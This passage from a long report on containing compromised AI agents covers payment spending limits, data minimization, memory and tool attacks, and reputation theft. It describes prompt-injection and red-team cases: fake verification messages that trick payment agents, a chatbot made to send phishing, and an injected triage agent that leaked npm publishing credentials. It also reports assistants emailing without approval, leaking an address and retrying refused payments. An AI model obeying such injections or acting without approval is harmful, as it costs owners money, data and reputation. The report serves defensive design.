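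The company that supplies the card details checks the purchase against the user's conditions before releasing the details, and the seller checks the order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires both companies to run these checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, even if they use language models for other work. It also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent time to finish.

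A mandate can restrict which sellers an agent pays, when it pays and how much. AP2's *Payment Mandate* distinguishes an amount range, which limits a single payment, from a budget, which limits the total of all payments under the mandate. Whoever enforces a budget has to keep track of what the agent has already spent.

The card networks give an agent its own payment token in place of the user's card number. Visa has the user confirm a purchase instruction with a passkey, a login that relies on the user's device instead of a password. Mastercard allows controls on individual transactions and sends merchants a record of the user's intent, including transaction limits and how long they remain valid.

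Other companies offer wallets that hold stablecoins. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, enforces limits per payment, day, week and month. An owner who sets no limit gets a default of 100 USDC (about $100) a month. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes limits per payment and per session, and Coinbase keeps the private keys where the agent cannot access them.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its version generally available in August 2026. AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a session that can last from 15 minutes to eight hours and can have a budget. AWS denies further payments once the session expires or the budget runs out.

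Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, has announced wallets whose owners will be able to set an allowance, an allowlist and a maximum payment. As of August 2026, customers could only reserve a name for their wallet.

| System | Ceiling on amounts | Control over recipients | When the limit ends or renews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Range per payment, optional budget | Permitted sellers | Ends on expiry; the budget doesn't renew |
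| Circle | Per payment, day, week and month | Allowed or blocked addresses | Renews each period |
| Coinbase | Per payment and per session | Blocks sanctioned addresses | Each session has its own cap |
| AWS | Optional budget per session | None in the session settings | Each session has its own budget |
| Cloudflare (planned) | Allowance and maximum payment | Allowlist | As the owner sets, for example weekly |

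Papper argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000, and that $10 is plenty for trying out online services that cost a few cents each. These payments do seem to be small. They often use x402, a protocol that lets a website ask for payment as part of an ordinary web request. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that researchers counted 136.7 million x402 payments on one blockchain over 280 days, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. However, the researchers classified 21% of the payments as fictitious and another 64% as transfers between linked wallets, so the average may be a poor guide to the size of real purchases.

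A $10 wallet keeps the owner's loss small, but it may not deter thieves, since the cheap campaign described earlier needed only $3 from each agent if the thief could keep everything.

A limit also covers only payments that go through the service enforcing it. Stablecoin users often authorise another party, such as a trading program, to withdraw up to a certain amount later. When an agent requests such an authorisation, Circle counts the whole amount against the limit. But its rules do not revoke existing authorisations, which the other party can use without going through Circle. An owner who adds a limit to an old wallet therefore has to cancel those authorisations separately.

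### 4,371 attempts to rob a payment agent

The largest test of an outside check is in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), whose author founded a company that sells such checks. The test used attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Contestants chatted with an AI agent at a simulated bank and tried to get it to pay a recipient its policy did not allow. They produced 4,371 usable attacks in 1,128 sessions.

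Uchibeke replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received only the contestant's last message in one trial and the full series of messages in another. Uchibeke ran these trials both with and without the outside check, which is software that compared each requested transfer with the policy before the simulated bank could act on it. Without the check, the bank carried out whatever transfer the model requested.

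The contest had five levels, and three of them had allowlists with either one or three approved recipients. The table covers those three.

| | No outside check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Trials with any payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Trials with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Fewer trials ran with the check than without it because some models did not complete all of theirs. Among the 68,970 cases that ran both ways, 105 led to a forbidden payment without the check and none did with it. The agents still made payments in more than a third of trials with the check, so it was not blocking everything.

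Zero failures is less impressive than the number of trials suggests. As with Hagverdiyev's scoped tokens, it is the expected result if the software works. The software examined 25,640 requests and refused 187, of which only 148 named a forbidden recipient. Allowing for dependence between trials in the same session, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on failures at 0.38% per session.

Without the check, models paid a forbidden recipient in 0.18% of trials, and five of the 14 models never did. But the 140 successful attacks came from 24 of 790 sessions, and 67 of them came from a single session. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do.

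One technique caused 112 of the failures. Contestants wrote a fake message saying that the bank had already verified the recipient, and this worked on seven models at least once. The outside check was unaffected because it looked up the recipient and did not use the conversation. No single attack worked on more than five models, so an owner could probably avoid a known attack by switching models, but Uchibeke points out that this would give no general protection against the next one.

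At another level, the policy allowed no payments, but the instructions told the model to call the payment tool anyway. The models made a payment in 5,362 of 22,320 trials without the check and in none of the 20,109 trials with it. Uchibeke does not count this as evidence about attackers, since a policy with no payment permission blocks every payment by design. The models made 9,385 requests in the 4,960 trials where they tried to pay, so they often tried again after a refusal.

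The study provides much stronger evidence for allowlists than for spending limits. Only 13 of the 187 refusals were for breaking a limit, and the main result counts payments to forbidden recipients, not money lost within the limits. If an attacker persuaded the agent to send a needless $900 to an approved supplier, the trial would count as a success for the check.

At the level with the strictest paperwork, models requested a payment in 79.4% of trials without the check, nearly always to the approved address. Some of these requests may have been legitimate, since the instructions allowed documented transfers to that address, but Uchibeke did not judge which ones were. The study also included no ordinary customers, so its results don't indicate how often the check would block a payment that an owner wanted.

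### A shirt for less than $30

An agent can stay within every spending limit and still make a purchase that its owner ruled out. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The user may have given the agent permission to shop weeks earlier, so the retailer receives a valid credential and cannot know about the later instruction.

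Luitel proposes turning each request into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the limits would be 15 minutes of searching and no purchases. The user would approve them before the agent starts, which adds a confirmation to each task. This applies the previous section's task-scoped authorization to money.

A spending limit would at least have capped the price of the mistake. The owner would have ended up with one unwanted shirt, which they could probably return.

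### Four hundred agents with $50 each

A business that runs 400 agents and lets each one spend $50 a day has authorised $20,000 a day. An attacker who compromises one agent can take only $50 a day. But agents at the same business often share a model, instructions and tools, so a document that misleads one may mislead many. If this happens at the start of a three-day weekend and nobody notices until the end, the business could lose $60,000.

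The business can also cap the total. Suppose each agent needs its $50 only one day in 25. On an average day, 16 agents spend a total of $800. If the days on which they need money are spread roughly at random, the total should almost never exceed $2,000, because more than 40 agents would have to need money on the same day. A shared cap of $2,000 would reduce the most the agents could spend in a day by 90% and rarely interfere with ordinary work.

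The calculation fails if the agents all need to spend at the same time, for example because they pay bills at the end of the month. The business should also keep the $50 limits, or one compromised agent could spend the whole $2,000. Even with those limits, an attacker who controls 40 agents could use up the shared cap and leave the other 360 unable to buy anything until the next day.

Limits add up across recipients too. If the wholesale firm lets its assistant pay each of 30 suppliers up to $1,000 a month, it has authorised $30,000 a month. Adding a supplier raises the total to $31,000, even though no supplier's limit has changed. Dakota, a payments company, guards against this in its system for agents. According to its *Amend a mandate*, an owner must have a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments to add a recipient, but not to remove one.

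An owner who uses several providers has to add up the agent's total spending themselves. If an agent has a Circle wallet, a card token and an AWS session, each company can enforce its own limit but probably can't see what the agent spends through the others.

### Limits that renew themselves

A limit of $50 a day allows a thief to take $1,500 in a 30-day month. If the limit follows the calendar day, the thief can take $50 just before midnight and another $50 just after. Counting all spending in the previous 24 hours would prevent this.

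Adding weekly and monthly ceilings to a daily one reduces how much a thief can take in a month. With Circle's four ceilings, an owner could allow $50 a day but only $150 a week and $300 a month. The agent could still make an occasional $50 purchase, but a thief who went unnoticed for a month would get at most $300.

A per-session spending limit resets whenever a new session starts. AWS offers an option that automatically creates or reuses a session with the owner's default limit. If the limit is $100 and each session lasts an hour, an agent can spend $2,400 in a day of consecutive sessions. The owner therefore has to control how often new sessions can start.

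Changing a spending limit can accidentally reset how much an agent has spent. Dakota explains that its customers once had to cancel a spending authorisation and create a new one to change the amount, which "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". If an agent had spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and its owner doubled the limit, the agent would get a full $20,000 and could spend $29,000 that month. Dakota now carries over the earlier spending, so the agent would have $11,000 left.

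Some spending limits never renew. Nevermined's *Delegations* describes a card authorisation with an expiry date, a maximum number of payments and a maximum total over its lifetime. This suits a task that ends, such as booking one trip. An assistant that pays suppliers every week would eventually reach one of these limits and need a new authorisation.

Other limits apply to each payment separately. In the concert example, an agent with a range of up to $1,000 might pay two sellers $900 each, and both payments would be within the range. AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting the mandate again unless the recipient rejected the first attempt, but a compromised agent might ignore this rule, so another party has to keep track of the first purchase.

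An AP2 budget requires this memory, but not all software that checks mandates has it yet. FARIGATE's software records the budget but doesn't yet enforce it across payments, which the company plans to add in a later version.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Cloudflare's planned controls limit single payments but not sequences of payments. The allowance in Cloudflare's announcement would cap the total, but an agent could stay under the cap and still make ten small purchases that make no sense together, such as subscribing to the same service under ten names.

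### Who can raise the limit?

In December 2012 and February 2013, criminals stole about $45 million from cash machines with counterfeit prepaid debit cards. American prosecutors, who announced charges in May 2013, said hackers broke into companies that processed the cards for two banks in the Middle East, raised the balances and removed the withdrawal limits. Accomplices then copied the card data onto blank cards. They made some 36,000 withdrawals, worth about $40 million, in 24 countries over about ten hours in February.

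The balances and the limits were entries in the processors' records, so anyone who could edit the records could remove both protections. The average February withdrawal was about $1,100, presumably because the cash machines had their own limits on each payout. The hackers had not removed those limits, which would explain why they needed so many accomplices. Limits protect an owner better when different companies enforce them, because an attacker then has to defeat each one separately.

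An attacker who steers an agent may be able to change a wallet's spending limits without breaking into the payment company. Circle emails the owner a code to confirm any change to these limits, but anyone who can read the inbox can use a code to log in to the wallet and change its spending policies. In its login instructions, Circle warns owners never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email.

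The wholesale firm's assistant reads the accounts mailbox all day. If the firm registered its wallet with that address, the assistant's effective authority, in Parkinson and colleagues' sense, would include raising its own spending limit. The firm could then lose everything in the wallet. It should register an address that the assistant cannot read, and keep the balance low in case it has overlooked another way for the assistant to raise the limit.

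Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale reported in *I-HITL* that AI agents can sometimes get around the human approval meant to restrain them (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, October 2026).

Some systems make spending limits harder to change. Cobo's *Spend limits* describes limits that stay fixed once the owner's agreement with the agent takes effect. Dakota requires changes to be signed by a second authorised person, who cannot be the one bound by the limit. An attacker who controls the agent and its usual signer would still need to get the second person's signature, by trickery or otherwise.

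Tricking a person may be the easier way around a spending limit. Cloudflare plans to let anyone who reaches a wallet's limit ask a person for an override, and Papper expects that person to check whether the spending was intentional. A compromised agent can also ask for an override and give a plausible reason. A very low limit would bring genuine requests every day. A somewhat higher limit that the agent rarely reaches could be safer, because each request would be unusual enough to investigate.

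Owners also need to be able to lower a limit quickly. At Dakota, lowering it below what the agent has already spent stops all further payments until the period ends, which is useful if the owner suspects a compromise. Raising a limit can be slower. If an increase takes effect only the next day, the owner has time to cancel one they did not request, but a genuine urgent invoice also has to wait.

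## How much data can an agent do without?

A spending limit does not protect data, because a thief can copy a whole customer file at once. The owner can instead give an agent, and let it keep, only the data its task needs, so that a thief cannot steal any other data from it. This practice is called data minimization.

### A privacy rule that also limits theft

The rule comes from privacy law. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to work out the minimum they need and hold no more. Judges can apply the rule to a single box on a form. In January 2025, according to the compliance company Legiscope, the EU's highest court ruled that a railway could not require customers to choose between Mr and Ms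 to buy a ticket.

Article 5 also limits how long an organisation may keep data that identifies people. Legiscope's *GDPR Data Minimisation and Storage Limitation in Practice* explains that following one rule does not excuse breaking the other. For example, an organisation that collects a customer's date of birth for no reason still breaks the rules if it deletes the date after a month.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that companies weaken the rule by defining their purposes as broadly as "improving services". The task a user gives an agent is a much stricter test. But the law covers only personal data. The wholesale firm's supplier discounts are not personal, though a competitor might pay to learn them.

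Schneier (2016), in *Data Is a Toxic Asset, So Why Not Throw It Out?*, argued that keeping data is a security risk. Storage had become so cheap that companies kept everything in case it turned out to be worth money, which left thieves more to steal. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had kept its customers' real names and card numbers when hackers broke in. Schneier pointed out that the site could have charged the card, opened the account and deleted the identifying details. He still thought there was "no better security than deleting the data", even though the site would have lost the income from automatic monthly payments and customers who forgot their passwords would have had more trouble getting back in.

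### Fetching one balance instead of the whole file

When an agent retrieves data from a file or database, the data enters the working text that the model reads at each step. Some of it then goes out in requests to other services, some goes into a memory that lasts between tasks, and a log may keep a copy of everything. An owner does best to limit what the agent retrieves, since data that never enters the working text can't reach those requests, the memory or the log.

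When a customer asks an AI agent about a bill, the firm's billing system can give the agent that customer's balance and due date instead of the whole record. The database can also enforce such limits itself. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes an older design, the Hippocratic database, which attaches permitted purposes to data and checks them at each request. An agent answering a billing question could then get the customer's balance but not their home address.

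When nobody has planned for a task, a model can choose which fields to share. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) builds an assistant out of two models. The first reads the user's task and profile and picks the facts appropriate to share. The second talks to the outside party and sees only those facts. The first model chooses before the conversation starts, so nothing the other party writes can influence its choice. If the conversation requires more data, the assistant has to ask the user.

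The test used 20 invented people and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The attacker asked for facts the task did not need and made up a reason, such as an alien invasion that only this information could stop. The table shows how each model did under attack.

| Model | Private facts withheld, no filter | Private facts withheld, with filter | Needed facts shared, no filter | Needed facts shared, with filter |
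|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 100% | 89% |
| Mistral | 35% | 91% | 96% | 90% |

Newer models are probably fooled less often by made-up stories about alien invasions, but the defence doesn't depend on that, because the second model can't reveal data it never received. The last two columns show the filter's drawback, which is that assistants using it failed to share between 10% and 18% of the facts that the tasks needed.

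The profiles were tidy lists of facts, unlike a mailbox. In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave web agents chats and emails that mixed useful facts with sensitive ones. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. It approved the change and mentioned the absence in its public comment.

Having a model strip sensitive data from the text beforehand, much as AirGapAgent does, gave disappointing results here. Warning the agent about such data and showing it worked examples worked better. With GPT-4o, the share of the 246 tasks without a leak rose from 64% to 92%, while the share completed fell from 46% to 42%. But a warning only makes the agent more careful with the data it holds, so an attacker who takes over the agent can still get all of it.

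### A form that asks for too much

An agent may also retrieve what its owner held back. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a short summary for a task, such as returning a purchase, but left out one fact that the website required. That fact was in records the agents could open, which also contained more sensitive material. Many of the agents searched the records for it, though a person might have left the field blank. Whatever the agents read during the search entered their working text.

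The website then offered optional fields, with notes suggesting that extra information would help. It used no hidden text and no instructions to abandon the task, so a prompt-injection filter might not flag it.

The researchers ran this on three agent programs and four kinds of task. They scored each completed form by how many kinds of unnecessary data about the user it contained and how sensitive those data were. The forms averaged 36% of the maximum score. They also disclosed 39% of the details the researchers tracked about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions.

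When agents filled in a medical form, strict instructions about which sources to open and which fields to complete ended the disclosure but cut task completion from 42% to about 30%. The agents still opened many of the forbidden records, so anyone who took over an agent could have read them.

Adding a separate check before submission lowered the disclosure score from 32% to 1% in a test with three models, while completion stayed at 65%. Another model compared the form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field that the summary didn't support. But the check lets every required field through, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put extra details in those, such as an employer's name. The check also reduces only the data the website receives, not the data the agent holds.

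When the summary was complete and the website didn't press for more, agents finished 83% of tasks and disclosed nothing they shouldn't have. This suggests giving an agent everything its task needs and cutting off its access to the rest, for example by running it in a browser that is not logged in to the user's accounts. Users can't foresee every field a website might add, so the agent also needs a way to ask them for missing information.

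### Placeholders for names

Some tasks need a document but not the names in it. An assistant can summarise a complaint about a late delivery without knowing who sent it. Software on a firm's own computers can replace names and account numbers with placeholders such as "CUSTOMER_1", send the edited text to an outside model, and put the real values back into the answer. A thief who gets the model's working text then sees placeholders instead of the names and account numbers.

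Software that hides identifying details has to catch nearly all of them. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) ran existing tools on 1,000 invented British documents, such as contracts and medical summaries, each with about 26 names, addresses and numbers. The best tool left at least one complete value visible in 58% of the documents. A tool that missed just 3.3% of values at random would leave at least one visible in the same share of such documents.

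Beskorovainyi's own tool did so in 0.2% of them. After two models had written summaries and replies from the cleaned documents, the tool restored at least 99% of its placeholders in English. In Russian, where surnames change with the grammar, it got more than one name in 20 wrong. Beskorovainyi developed the tool on documents from the same generator and did not test it on real ones, so it would probably do worse on a real mailbox.

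Models can often answer just as well without the sensitive details in a prompt. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took people's requests to chatbots and searched for the version that revealed the least but still got an equally good answer. For GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details and make another 8.6% vaguer. For the smallest model, they could delete only 19.3%.

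Answers did not get worse, because the search rejected any version of the request that made them worse. But it checked for this by comparing each answer with the answer to the full request, so it can identify unnecessary details only after the model has seen them all. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose in advance which details to keep, the models usually kept more than they needed.

Placeholders give less protection when an attacker manipulates the agent. If a prompt injection makes an assistant email "CUSTOMER_1 owes AMOUNT_1" to a stranger, the firm's software may fill in the real values before sending the message. The firm should therefore set the software to restore a customer's details only in messages to that customer.

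### What other services receive

Agents also give data away when they use other services. In an example from *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026), a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the weather service the hospital's name and street address, when "New York" would have been enough. The service's operator can log the request and infer that the user may have cancer.

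Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests. The models put unnecessary sensitive data into 81% to 88% of their tool calls. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

The researchers then wrote software that edits each call before the agent sends it, for instance by deleting an optional field or replacing an address with a city. On 307 calls, the software reduced a score for unnecessary exposure by 81% to 92%, depending on the model. The score leaves out anything the software fails to recognise, and the basic version recognised fewer than half of direct identifiers such as phone numbers. In a test with simulated services, 16 of 20 tasks still worked. The other four failed because they needed a map and the software had removed the address.

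### What the agent remembers and what the logs keep

Many agents save notes or past conversations to use in later tasks. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes an attack that extracts private information from this memory through carefully written queries, without breaking into the system that stores it. Information can leak even when each user has a separate memory. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious tool collects the remembered details that agents routinely include in their requests. The tool also plants instructions in the memory that restart the attack in later sessions.

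Deleting memory on a schedule limits how much such attacks can collect. Suppose the wholesale firm's assistant answers 20 customers a day and saves a note about each. After two years of 250 working days each, its memory holds 10,000 notes. If the assistant deletes each note after ten working days, a thief finds only 200. A customer who reopens a dispute after a month will have to explain it again, although the billing system will still have the invoices.

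An agent has to remember some facts for longer. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) proposes a memory in two parts. Software removes the private values from the notes the agent can search, and a protected store keeps the exact values, releasing one only if the task needs it and the user consents.

*MemPrivacy* (2026) found in tests that placeholders naming the type of data they replaced kept an agent's memory much more useful than generic ones did, and that masking values permanently was worse still. An assistant that finds "PHONE_1" in its notes can tell that it has a number to call, but it can't tell what kind of data "HIDDEN_1" replaced.

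Logs should hold less data too, because a full log is a second copy of everything the agent has read. The firm could record that the assistant looked up customer 214's balance at 10:05 and leave out the balance. It could still notice a thousand lookups in an hour. But after a prompt injection, investigators would want the exact text that misled the agent, so the firm might keep full logs for two weeks, somewhere the agent can't read, and then delete them automatically.

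### An affair in the Enron emails

An owner deciding what an agent may keep needs some idea of what a thief would want. Standard tools look for data with a recognisable pattern, such as card numbers. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could find more in half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron.

In emails from Enron's staff, a standard tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and almost a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found more than 600, with less than 5% wrong. The model cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. The researchers estimate that the model is worth paying for if a password is worth more than 40 cents. They caution that people now send fewer passwords by email than Enron's staff did.

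In the second test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to, a task with no pattern to search for. One options trader discussed groceries with a woman the model took to be his wife. He also exchanged flirtatious emails with a coworker and arranged to meet her for breakfast. The model correctly concluded that he was having an affair, although the researchers had not asked about affairs.

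Processing every employee's emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars in 2025. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, which is too much for an attack on random mailboxes unless a few victims pay a lot. The model may have read about the Enron emails in training, since they have been public for two decades, but the method also worked on private material. Models given 540 photos taken by one of the researchers extracted relatives' dates of birth and addresses, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice.

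The trader might have paid to keep the emails about breakfast secret, even though no criminal market would have bought them. A model that can find such material makes a mailbox worth more to a thief and makes harmless data harder to recognise. A filter for passwords and card numbers would leave all the trader's emails in place, and a person reading them one at a time might see nothing wrong with most of them. An owner is therefore safer judging each item by its purpose than by whether it looks dangerous.

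### Where minimization falls short

An assistant is useful partly because it knows the context, so minimization can make an agent easier to fool. If the wholesale firm's assistant can read three years of a supplier's invoices, it may notice that the fraudulent one looks unusual, but it can't make that comparison if it sees only the current invoice.

As with permissions, it is hard to say in advance what data a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists this among the unsolved problems. If the owner provides too little, either the task fails, as the map requests without an address did, or the agent goes looking for the missing data.

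Removing names doesn't make text anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and text from pseudonymous users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and from participants in interviews for Anthropic. The agent identified people with high precision, matching what a human investigator would need hours to do. Earlier methods needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but this one works on ordinary writing.

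If the firm replaces a customer's name with "CUSTOMER_1", a thief may still recognise the only bakery in a small town that orders rye flour and always pays late. The firm could remove the town, the flour and the late payments too, but then the assistant could not answer questions about them.

Minimization also has to come before the theft. The firm can cancel a stolen token, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can make a thief forget a fact or delete every copy of it. *data is the new toxic waste* (2020) adds that leaks accumulate, because thieves keep old data and combine it with whatever leaks next. A file that identifies nobody today may identify people after another company leaks a matching one. A customer can change a phone number after a leak, but not a date of birth.

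## Can identity and reputation be made worthless to a thief?

A bank can cancel the wholesale firm's stolen access token and issue another that works just as well, because the bank trusts the firm, not the token. No one can replace the firm's reputation this way. Its suppliers ship goods before payment because it has paid them for years, and a new name would have no such record.

People rely on a good name partly because it is hard to replace, so a name that was worthless to a thief would be worth very little to its owner. At best, the owner can let the agent use only a small part of the name's reputation.

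### Why a useful name is worth stealing

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what happens when people can change their names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each can look up what the other player has done under their current name in earlier rounds. The table gives a player's score for one round.

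| | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round by cheating them in return. A cheater gains one point and then loses two, so cheating leaves them worse off.

If players can change names freely, one who cheats can take a new name and look like a newcomer. Cheating remains tempting unless newcomers lose, on average, at least the one point that a player gains by cheating. A newcomer who cooperates with an established player and gets cheated scores −1 instead of 1, a loss of two points. When few players join or leave in each round, established players therefore have to cheat newcomers about half the time. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues" and proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes,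 no stable pattern of behaviour does much better.

Honest newcomers bear the burden. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each round, the average score falls from 1 to about 0.95. In one real example from Friedman and Resnick, strangers swapped cards for the game Magic online, and the trader without an established reputation had to send a card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

The model is about people who abandon their own names, but it also implies a minimum value for a stolen one. An established name must be worth at least what its holder could gain by cheating once, or the holder would cheat and start again under a new name. A thief can take that gain and leave the owner with the dues.

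This holds only if other people cannot tell the thief from the owner, and if whoever has the name can use it for everything. Owners can try to change either condition.

### Messages in the owner's name

An attacker can use an agent that sends email to write as its owner. The security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing AI customer service chatbots and earned more than $50,000 in rewards for the flaws he reported. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes one of his methods. Many chatbots will email a customer a copy of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that a chatbot treated him as a genuine customer, then typed an instruction that made it send someone else a phishing email from the company's own address.

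People often check for phishing by looking at the sender's address, which would not have helped here because the address was genuine. A fraudulent email does its damage as soon as the recipient acts on it, perhaps within minutes. The company can send a correction, but a customer who has just received a fraudulent email from the same address has reason to doubt the correction too.

Agents have also misused their owners' names with no attacker involved. In August 2026 the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that Instinct, an AI personal assistant, had sent an email on her behalf without approval, according to The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). Stanton called the email "innocuous". The next month, a user claimed that ChatGPT had written to the FBI from their Gmail account without permission, according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends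 email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026). A YouTuber said that Meta's Muse AI had ruined a sale and given out his home address, after which a stranger turned up, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*.

The users reported these incidents themselves, and none of their reports establishes a lasting loss of reputation. The incidents differ in how much the user can repair, since a user can explain to the FBI that they didn't want an email sent but can't make a stranger forget an address.

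### Email domains and seller accounts

A hijacked agent can also damage the reputation of its email address. Email providers decide whether to deliver a message partly by the record of the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. Suppose the wholesale firm normally sends 400 emails a day, and an attacker gets its assistant to send 20,000 phishing emails overnight. Providers may then start sending the domain's mail to junk folders, including the firm's real invoices.

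The firm can stop the phishing within hours, but rebuilding the domain's reputation by sending ordinary mail will probably take much longer. Moving to a new domain may not be quicker, because providers tend to be wary of one with no history. The firm would have to accept this distrust until it built a record, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues.

Seller accounts on a marketplace work similarly. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies suggesting that negative comments lowered eBay sellers' prices, at least for some kinds of product. They also describe a buyer whose purchase went wrong by accident. The seller sent him a cheque for more than the price of the item and asked him not to leave a negative comment. That seller preferred to lose more than the whole sale rather than get one bad comment, so an agent that cheats a single customer could cost its owner more than a thief would make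 from the sale.

An owner who recovers a stolen seller account still has the bad reviews the thief earned unless the marketplace removes them. At the time of the paper, eBay let members change their user names but moved their old comments to the new name. This made it harder for cheats to escape a bad record, and it would also have made it harder for a theft victim to escape the record the thief left.

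### Malicious software from trusted publishers

The best evidence about stolen identities comes from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Programmers install new versions of a package largely because they trust its publisher, and few read all the code.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages on npm, a registry of JavaScript code, by impersonating developers. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that the worm searched a developer's system for credentials, logged in to npm as that developer, inserted malicious code into other packages and published them. Each stolen identity gave the worm access to everyone who trusted that developer.

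*Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, from npm's owner GitHub, announced that certain access tokens would expire within seven days. It also urged developers to adopt trusted publishing, in which the service that builds a package proves its identity to npm at each release instead of using a stored token. The service also signs a public record, called provenance, of where it built the package.

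A seven-day limit would do little against a worm that publishes automatically. Trusted publishing leaves no publishing token to steal, but attackers can take over a developer's GitHub account and have the build service sign their code.

On 4 August 2026, attackers began a large-scale attack using an account behind keyv, a package with about 127 million downloads a week, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). They added a credential-stealing worm to the source code and immediately released it with valid provenance. The worm spread to more than 430 packages, though TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count. Later that month, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, also with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised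 in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a smaller attack in September that shows how quickly this can happen. An intruder used one developer's account for 105 minutes. The intruder changed three lines so that any change to the main code would start a release, then made the release process run unattended. The working malicious version was the latest one for just under 36 minutes. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, explained why this version had a valid signature: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had succeeded against any organisation.

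Trusted publishing can also have flaws. One left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026).

Attackers gained access to one publisher's account through an AI agent. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, used the agent to sort incoming problem reports on GitHub. The AI Incident Database records that someone reportedly used prompt injection against this agent and a weakness in the build system to obtain publishing credentials. On 17 February 2026, an attacker used a token that was still valid to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. OpenClaw is not malicious, and a security researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considered the overall impact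 low. A different payload could have done far more harm.

Cline revoked the token and marked the release as one to avoid the same day. A publisher can usually regain an account that quickly, but this does not undo what happened on users' machines. The August worm collected users' credentials for npm, GitHub, AWS and Stripe, so anyone who had installed it needed to replace those credentials. None of these reports measures how many users stopped trusting the publishers afterward.

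### Facts that nobody can reissue

A fingerprint is even harder to replace than a good reputation. If a thief copies the fingerprint, it immediately and permanently stops being secret.

The value of a copied fingerprint depends on how services use fingerprints. When a phone uses a fingerprint to unlock a key stored on the device, the service receives only a proof made with that key. If a thief takes the phone, the owner can cancel the key and register another. But if a service accepts a stored fingerprint image or voice recording from an agent, anyone who copies that file can use it indefinitely. The owner should give the agent a replaceable key instead and withhold the fingerprint, like any other data the agent doesn't need.

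Friedman and Resnick proposed a digital identifier that its holder could not replace. An intermediary would issue each person at most one per online community. It would sign the identifier without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature, so it could not link the identifier to the person. Members could then trust newcomers, because a cheat could not return under a second trusted identifier.

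If a thief took one of these identifiers, the owner could not get another for that community. But the theft would not affect the owner's standing in other communities, because they would use different identifiers. A fingerprint, by contrast, is the same everywhere, so one theft affects every service that relies on it.

### When an agent's words bind its owner

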